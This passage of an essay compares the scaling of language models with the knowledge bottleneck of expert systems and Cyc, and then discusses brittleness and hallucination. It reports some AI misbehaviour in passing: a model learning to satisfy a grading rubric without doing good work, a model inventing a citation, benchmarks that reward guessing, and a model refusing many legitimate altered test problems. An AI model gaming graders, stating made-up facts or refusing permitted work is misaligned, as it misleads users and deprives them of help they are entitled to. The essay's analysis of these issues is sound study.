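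But the expert's role has changed since SACON. Its expert had to explain how to choose an analysis, down to the stress level at which fatigue becomes a concern. To build a practice environment for the same job now, an expert could supply a few hundred structures and the results of a slow, thorough simulation of each. The model would choose a quicker analysis, and a program would score how closely its result matched the simulation's. The expert has to define success but not explain how to achieve it. This avoids Polanyi's problem, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't give instructions for.

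The other difference, proponents claim, is that a model can learn skills from one task that help it with others. SACON's rule about metal fatigue was useful only for metal fatigue. A model that learns to find a mistake in one program by testing it piece by piece may use the same method on other programs, and perhaps on a set of accounts. If so, training a model in the hundredth field should take far fewer hours of expert work than training it in the first.

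Companies' total spending on experts can't settle whether this is happening. They might spend heavily because each task teaches a model a great deal, or because each teaches so little that they need millions of tasks. A better measure is how many expert hours it takes to bring models to a given standard in a new field, and whether that number falls as models master more fields. Cyc's 1985 plan had a similar measure, the number of new concepts each encyclopedia article required, but the labour of entering knowledge never shrank as the plan implied.

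The old problem is most likely to return in grading rules. Suppose a company wants a model to review contracts. No program can tell whether a review is good, so a lawyer lists what it should do, such as identify a liability with no upper limit and explain the risk in plain language. Another model then marks the answers against the list. The list is a small expert system for marking, with the same weaknesses. The lawyer will leave out things too obvious to mention or too hard to describe, and the model can learn to satisfy every item and still write a review that no client should rely on. Somebody then has to notice and add another item. Bennett and Engelmore's last phase of building an expert system was similar, with single rules added to deal with obscure cases.

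Where a program can check the answer, developers can replace much of the missing human text with computation, and the comparison with expert systems fails. In fields like law, teaching and management, they still have to pay experts for their judgment, so the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck has at least partly returned. In METR's November 2026 tests, its staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, which suggests that skill learned on checkable tasks doesn't yet remove the need for this expert labour.

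## Whether the present bet is still a bet on scale

In 2020, scaling a language model meant adding parameters and text. By 2026 it also meant reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and extensive research into better training methods. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the original bet is succeeding or its backers have replaced it with another.

### Three claims under one name

People who say that scaling will reach general intelligence may mean any of three things. "Pretraining alone" is the claim that a big enough model, trained to predict enough text, will reach it with nothing important added. "Compute alone" allows every present use of computation, including reinforcement learning and inference compute, but no new methods. "Compute plus research" also allows ordinary research into better methods. The claims get weaker in that order, and so easier to defend.

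The view that pretraining alone is enough is hard to attribute to anyone in its pure form. Gwern's 2020 essay comes close, but the "diverse experience" it calls for could include much more than text, so the essay fits the view that compute alone is enough about as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still gives pretraining the leading role. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the field's other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, but this falls short of saying that pretraining is enough.

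Altman came close to attributing a model's intelligence to compute alone in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that these resources are mainly training compute, data and inference compute.

Leading figures now more commonly bet on compute plus research than on compute alone. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him alongside Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis thinks existing techniques might scale up to general intelligence "with some innovation", but gives roughly even odds that "one or two big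 ideas" are still missing. Whether he is backing the bet or hedging it depends on how big an idea can be and still count as ordinary research. LeCun was clearer in 2025, saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."

### What changed after 2024

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, so outsiders can now see roughly when pretraining improved. OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length.

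In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with loss figures for his own company's models. The table takes its numbers from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne explains that the index puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on a common scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

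| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Most of the gains of 2024 and 2025 therefore came from something other than better prediction of text.

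Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates for a source of progress besides scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of ability and found that three had sped up. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

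Progress in pretraining then sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining never hit a plateau and had only become boring. He would still like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether the improvement came from scale.

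### The price of reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Ord used OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3 to work out how much computation the gains from reinforcement learning had required. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised a model's score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take a 10,000-fold increase. This fits the o3 chart, where the score rose from 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning compute grew about 10,000-fold.

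Ord then compared this with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that increasing pretraining compute 100-fold, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, the same improvement would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

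Scaling up reinforcement learning was good value at first because companies had started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much of it raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. That left companies with inference compute to scale, which they have to pay for again every time someone uses the model.

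*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found time horizons growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was about 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

Ord's arithmetic may still be right. He was estimating the gains from more computation if methods stayed the same, but they changed. His analysis is a serious objection to betting on compute alone, since a million-fold increase in something this expensive is out of reach, but a much weaker objection to betting on compute plus research.

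### What better methods contributed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes, after a year of research, to reach the same ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that bought no more chips would still gain the equivalent of a 100-fold increase in compute, about one GPT generation, in a little over two and a half years (log 100/log 6).

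Kaplan goes further and says that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from algorithmic progress. He and Sam McCandlish led the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. Both now say that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

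In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to identify the sources of these improvements. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better models and training procedures gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

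That is far below sixfold, partly because Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and anything companies keep secret. Their models were also tiny, and many improvements work only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up example in which a new design saves 10 per cent on a small training run and makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Patel and Han suspect that research on models was valuable mainly because it made large runs possible, by fixing things that break when a network gets very big.

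If a method is useful only at 10²⁵ operations, it makes little sense to ask whether scale or ideas deserve the credit. A company needs enough computers to benefit from the method, and it will waste those computers without the method.

Cyc's efficiency appears to have improved far more slowly than that of language models, though the comparison is rough. The cost of adding an assertion to Cyc fell about sevenfold between 1990–2010 and the years after 2015. Over 15 to 20 years, that is a fall of 9 to 12 per cent a year, while the sixfold gain in Ho and colleagues' estimate is a fall of 83 per cent in one year. Cyc's figure is dollars per fact entered, and a cheaper fact may be less useful. Ho and colleagues' figure is computation per unit of measured ability, which is much closer to what people want to know, but it leaves out the salaries and experiments that went into finding the better methods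 and relies on benchmarks that developers try hard to do well on.

### Whether pure scaling has failed

Marcus thinks the matter is settled. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, written around the field's main conference in December 2025, he recalls predicting in 2022 that bigger models would keep having trouble with reliability, reasoning and unusual cases, and that scaling would never produce general intelligence. "It didn't," he writes. He had already told Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that companies doing big training runs were not getting the results they expected.

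The loss figures partly support him. Progress in 2024 and 2025 came largely from things that the slogan "scale is all you need" doesn't cover, so anyone who expected pretraining alone to drive it was wrong. But "failed" is too strong. GPT-4.5 was bigger and did predict text better, and companies may have moved to reinforcement learning because it was a cheaper way to improve their models at the time. Nobody has yet tested how far pretraining alone can go.

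The ideas that worked, reinforcement learning and long reasoning, run on the same sort of networks as before and use even more computation. They are not the ones Marcus recommends, which are world models, causal reasoning and neurosymbolic systems (neural networks combined with explicit symbols and rules).

Many researchers share his doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of the field in AAAI (2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve general intelligence. Of the 475 participants, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent were from companies, so probably few had seen the leading companies' unpublished results.

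The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the survey as a verdict on language models, but the question was about scaling all current AI approaches. Someone who expected one missing idea to be found within two years would have given the same answer as someone who expected to wait fifty. The report also came out in March 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old. It shows that most respondents rejected the idea that compute alone would be enough for AGI, but not what they thought of compute combined with research.

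Some prominent doubters have raised money to try other approaches. Transformer reports that LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs each raised about $1 billion to work on world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning without imitating human data. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million. Of these companies' approaches, its approach is the closest to what Lenat and Marcus proposed.

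Most of this money is going into scaling something other than language models. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, describes today's world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and a leap like the one to GPT-3 would take far more data. Silver is betting on a general learning method and a lot of simulated experience. These researchers think language models are the wrong thing to scale, which is a different objection from the one that led to Cyc's failure.

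### How long a missing idea might take

The doubters say that something as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is still missing. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if they are right, the delay need not be long. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the remaining wait will be about as long as the wait so far.

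If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one breakthrough and the next, and the last one came *a* years ago, the chance that the next arrives within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer dates from 2017, so *a* is 9, and the chance of an equal advance within three years is 3/12, or 25 per cent. The table applies the formula to other items on Alexander's list.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
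|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The formula that gives a one-in-four chance of success within three years also gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years, so it offers little reason to be confident of either. The result also depends almost entirely on which row one picks, and therefore on how big the missing idea is, which the two sides disagree about. Someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, would have found the same 25 per cent chance of success within three years, but the next advance on Alexander's list came 34 years later.

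Even if another advance as big as the transformer arrives, it might not be the one that general intelligence requires. If there is an even chance that it is, the 25 per cent drops to about 12 per cent.

Alexander argues that even if easy discoveries run out, the number of researchers has grown very quickly and AI systems will soon add to it, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for a new method. He also thinks a new method would catch up fast, because the computers to scale it already exist. That is plausible for a new kind of language model, but less so for world models, which need first-person video of people doing ordinary things. Such video is so scarce that companies pay people to record it with head-mounted cameras.

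Alexander's argument still shows that general intelligence isn't necessarily far away, even if language models are not enough to reach it. Marcus partly agrees. He told Hoffmann that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". Alexander's formula puts the chance of one within a decade at 53 per cent.

### AI that works on AI

AI systems may already be speeding up the search. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure this, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

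Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

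Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be helping researchers far more than the overall figure suggests. Her reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has two main steps:

1. Ability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old pace and accounts for between a third and a half of normal progress, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. She allows for 2 to 3.
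2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and the computers available for experiments don't increase, output grows only as the square root of labour. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

She raises this to about tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain. But with an overall speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, the same two steps give only about a threefold gain in labour.

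Lenat hoped for something similar when he talked about priming the pump, but Cyc's builders never showed that it was happening. METR, an outside group, has looked for it at Anthropic and says that it is happening, but readers can't check most of the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump this year and an otherwise unchanged trend.

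If METR is right, the bet on compute plus research starts to become a bet on scale again, because more computers could run more automated researchers, and those would find the better methods.

### Extending a method or redefining a bet

Cyc's proponents kept revising their estimate of the critical mass it needed, so no result could count against their claim. The methods behind language models have changed a great deal since 2020, and proponents of scaling need some way to show that they are not changing their claim too.

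A change can reasonably be said to extend a method if it leads to a new forecast that could fail, and the forecast comes true. If the change only explains why an old forecast was wrong, it redefines the bet. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged scientific research programmes in much this way. Whoever makes the change should also record the old claim as lost, or at least unproven.

The shift to reinforcement learning does well by this standard. OpenAI's o1 charts showed roughly how much more compute further gains would take, and o3, with ten times as much training, performed close to that trend. Proponents have been worse at admitting that pretraining alone fell short of their expectations.

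A bet on compute plus research is harder to test. Alexander suggests that if language models ever stall, companies will try whatever new methods they have until one works, and scaling will continue from there. He may well be right, but then almost any route to general intelligence would count as a win for scaling. To keep it a bet, proponents have to commit to numbers, for instance that efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year. Several years at twofold would then count against them. And if LeCun's architecture reaches general intelligence first, LeCun should get the credit, even if it runs on the same computers.

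Sceptics have to meet the standard too. Marcus titled a 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but his complaint is now about pure scaling, a much narrower target. Deep learning produced the gains that followed the essay. If each new technique counts as one of the "other ideas" he was asking for, no success by language models could count against him. Since 2014, however, he has proposed one test that doesn't depend on how the system works. An AI would have to watch a new film and answer questions about its plot, jokes and irony as reliably as an ordinary viewer.

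LeCun's position is easier to test, since a language model that reached general intelligence without a new architecture would refute it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives an example of a sceptic openly changing position. He doubts that superintelligence will come as fast or change as much as enthusiasts expect, but he accepts that they are right about the direction. He also argues that responsible sceptics should avoid confidently predicting that deep learning is about to hit a wall.

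## Brittleness and hallucination

Marcus's oldest complaint about scaling is that it doesn't make language models reliable. Critics usually call this problem brittleness or hallucination, which are better treated separately. Expert systems were extremely brittle but rarely made things up, so hallucination can't explain their failure. An argument that language models will fail as expert systems did therefore has to rest on brittleness. Hallucination is a new problem and a separate objection to language models.

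### Measles in a Chevrolet

John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, gave an early definition of brittleness in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limitations.

Lenat's story about a rusty car, told in full in *Common Sense Reasoning*, is the stock example of brittleness. Someone runs a program for diagnosing skin diseases on a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks whether there are spots on the body, what colour they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere. The user truthfully answers yes, reddish-brown and no, and the program diagnoses measles.

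The program reasoned correctly from its rules, and the rules may be perfectly good ones for people. They don't apply to cars, but nobody had thought to write a rule saying so. (It didn't help that cars also have bodies and trunks.)

McCarthy gave the example of Mycin, which matched specialists at choosing antibiotics for the infections it was built to handle. But if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of untreated diarrhoea long before then. Mycin did reject the names of bacteria it had no rules for, but it gave no warning when it recognised every word and the situation was still outside its competence.

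Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge. People have limits too, but their plateau is much broader and the slope is gentler. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on common knowledge about leaks in water pipes, and finally on turning the circuit off and on or hitting it.

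### An article nobody wrote

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as true. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent article in the European Journal of Internal Medicine, a real journal, and attributed it to people who had published there.

This request was well within the range of the model's training data, where medical citations are common, and the model had learned very well what they look like. It put together a journal, author names and a title that plausibly went together, without recalling any such article.

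In the measles case, one can find the rules that led to the mistake and add a rule that patients must be alive. No rule or fact led to the invented citation, so there is nothing similar to correct. The two faults can also occur separately. A model that gives the wrong birthday for an obscure chemist is hallucinating, even though the question is ordinary. An illegal move late in a long puzzle shows brittleness, but the model hasn't necessarily stated anything false about the world.

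### What it takes never to hallucinate

An expert system with correct rules arguably doesn't hallucinate. If the user enters only true facts, the rules have no exceptions, and the engine makes only valid inferences, every conclusion is true. If no rule applies, the program reaches no conclusion.

*Common Sense Reasoning* describes a program that approved a car loan for an applicant who gave his age as 18 and said he had held the same job for 20 years. The applicant had probably made a typing error, and the program drew a false conclusion from it.

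Rules without exceptions are also rare outside mathematics and definitions, so Cyc marked many of its assertions as true only by default. Lenat's example about noses and hearts, for instance, is false for heart surgeons at work. When Lenat's team moved from a single field to common sense, they gave up the guarantee, because Cyc could now reason correctly from its rules and still reach a false conclusion.

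*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, but few people would find much use for it. Expert systems were limited in a similar but milder way. Mycin, for instance, avoided having to understand English by asking all the questions itself and accepting only single words or standard phrases in reply.

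### Why prediction produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucination by comparing the task of producing a true statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is true. Producing is at least as hard, because a model that reliably produces true statements gives them high probabilities and false ones low probabilities, so anyone can use those probabilities to tell them apart. If the probabilities separate true statements from false ones poorly, the model must also be producing false statements.

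To make this exact, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The test accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements wrongly sorted) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from how often things actually occur.

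Suppose a model is asked for one person's birthday, has no information about it, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so the test rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test cases, so the share wrongly sorted is one half. V is 1, E is 364 and δ is zero, so the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model choosing a date at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

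Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements that the test accepts, it could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities, and training pushes it to do so. Even if the training text contains no mistakes, a pretrained model that never stated a falsehood would usually have to be badly calibrated, which training discourages.

The formula doesn't identify which facts a model will get wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave a lower limit on the error rate for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The limit is the share of such facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

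Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how much one hasn't seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a model's training data, many others probably never appear, and the model has no way to work out a birthday it has never seen.

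More training text should reduce hallucination about moderately famous people, because it repeats facts that used to appear only once. But it also adds new people who are mentioned only once, so scaling should shift hallucination towards more obscure facts without ending it.

Other errors come from a weakness in the model and can disappear completely. The language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spells the word out one letter at a time and correctly answers 1.

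### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark every answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both can answer 60 correctly, and on each of the other 40 their best guess has a one in four chance of being right. On those 40, one model always guesses and the other responds "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is 3 points when t is 75 per cent.

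| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score with deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Under ordinary marking, the guesser wins by ten points, so a developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to train models that guess. Deducting 3 points for each wrong answer reverses this. A guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right then loses 2 points on average (0.25 − 0.75 × 3), and guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75 per cent.

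OpenAI's 2025 figures for two of its small reasoning models are much like this example. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini, released a few months later, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

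The newer model was still poor at judging when to answer. It was wrong on 54 per cent of the questions it attempted, so with points deducted for wrong answers, it would have scored higher by attempting none. The error rate on everyday questions is much lower, because OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that earlier models had got wrong.

Hallucination hasn't fallen steadily from one model to the next either. On OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures, the hallucination rate rose from 16 per cent for o1 to 33 per cent for o3, its more capable successor. The share of correct answers also rose, from 47 to 59 per cent, because o3 made more claims overall. These 2025 figures don't show how the models of late 2026 perform, but they suggest that the hallucination rate depends at least as much on what developers train models to do when an answer is uncertain as on how capable the models are.

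### Changing the names and numbers

Researchers can test for brittleness by taking a question that a model answers correctly and changing something that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems into templates, filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting questions.

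Scores varied between versions that required the same reasoning. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, scored about 15 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Most models also did better on the original problems than on the variants, possibly because some of the originals had been in their training text. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the stronger models in the study.

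Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Details like this cut one small model's performance by 65 per cent, and o1-preview, among the best models then available, also did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't really reason.

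That may be too strong, since a schoolchild might also subtract the small kiwis, assuming the problem mentioned them for a reason. But it is a clear case of brittleness, because the models could do the arithmetic and one irrelevant clause still made them fail without warning.

Newer models do much better on the milder changes. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. It got 97.9 per cent of the originals and 96.6 per cent of the altered versions right. It solved the original but missed the altered version in only 18 pairs. This is a small study by one person, and it did not test adding irrelevant details, which had lowered scores the most. The altered problems had been public for about a year when Haiku 4.5 came out, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

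*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) made much stranger changes to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. It altered the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, weaving two problems together letter by letter, or writing the text back and forth across a grid, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped. Claude 4.6 Opus refused to answer many of the altered problems, which makes it less useful but isn't brittleness, because the user can see that it has failed. Models with downloadable weights did far worse. Their accuracy fell by up to 54 per cent on average, and they failed completely on some of the changes. Some of this may come from the set-up, which counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of room to finish it.

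A third test checked whether models could recover from a mistake planted in their reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that an arithmetic error in an intermediate step lowered accuracy by 58 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters, 56 per cent for one with 4 billion and 35 per cent for one with 8 billion. The drop was 7 per cent for GPT 5.2 and 3 per cent for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. These models differ in more than size, but the pattern fits the view that scale and better training reduce brittleness.

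### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent argument that language models are brittle uses puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution without changing the method.

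*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) found that reasoning models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks. The models even wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on how well such models reason.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles in the study had no solution. Other critics suspected that models had run out of room to list all the moves, but this doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves, which fit easily, and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

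*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a better objection, that a problem can have a long solution without being hard. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to choose. In preliminary tests, the same models solved the 15-disk version, which takes 32,767 moves, with very high accuracy when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves.

The collapse doesn't necessarily mean much, because small error rates compound over long tasks. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would complete the seven-disk puzzle 28 per cent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8 per cent and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts.

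A sceptic can still fairly reply that a model that understood the rule should be able to follow it for 255 moves, and that a program for such a famous puzzle is easy to copy from memory. The dispute shows that the models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures step by step, but not that they lacked the procedure.

Writing a program prevents slips in a long calculation but not a misreading of the problem. One of Kutakh's problems is about a man with three pen pals. Each sends him two five-page letters a week, and he answers every letter with one of the same length. He writes a page every six minutes, so he spends three hours a week writing. When Haiku 4.5 had to solve the original version by writing and running code one step at a time, it answered six hours on all eight attempts, apparently because it also counted the letters he receives. The code ran without error but, like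 the measles program, it applied correct steps to a wrong starting point.

### Whether the errors are built in

Marcus thinks that errors like these are a permanent feature of neural networks. In the interview with Hoffmann, he describes an experiment he published in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which always end in 0. The networks could copy new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. A person would assume the rule was to copy every digit, but copying all but the last digit and then writing 0 fits the training examples equally well.

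He concluded from this that networks handle cases close to their training examples (interpolation) but break down on distant ones (extrapolation). He thinks *GSM-Symbolic* shows the same fault in today's models. He also argues that these models work with long lists of examples and never learn the abstract idea behind them, and that this is why telling a model not to hallucinate doesn't reliably stop it.

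One reply is that a wider range of examples extends the region the training data covers. A few odd numbers in the training set would have ruled out the wrong rule. Marcus can correctly answer that some other region will always be missing, but this matters much less if people rarely ask about the missing regions.

Before GPT-4 came out, Marcus offered to bet Scott Alexander that he and Ernest Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures in it within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He thought the failures would prove little, since each model solved more problems than the one before and Marcus couldn't name a type of problem that no future model would solve. Alexander also tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. Nobody thinks five-year-olds lack some essential part of the mind, so silly mistakes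 are weak evidence that a model lacks one.

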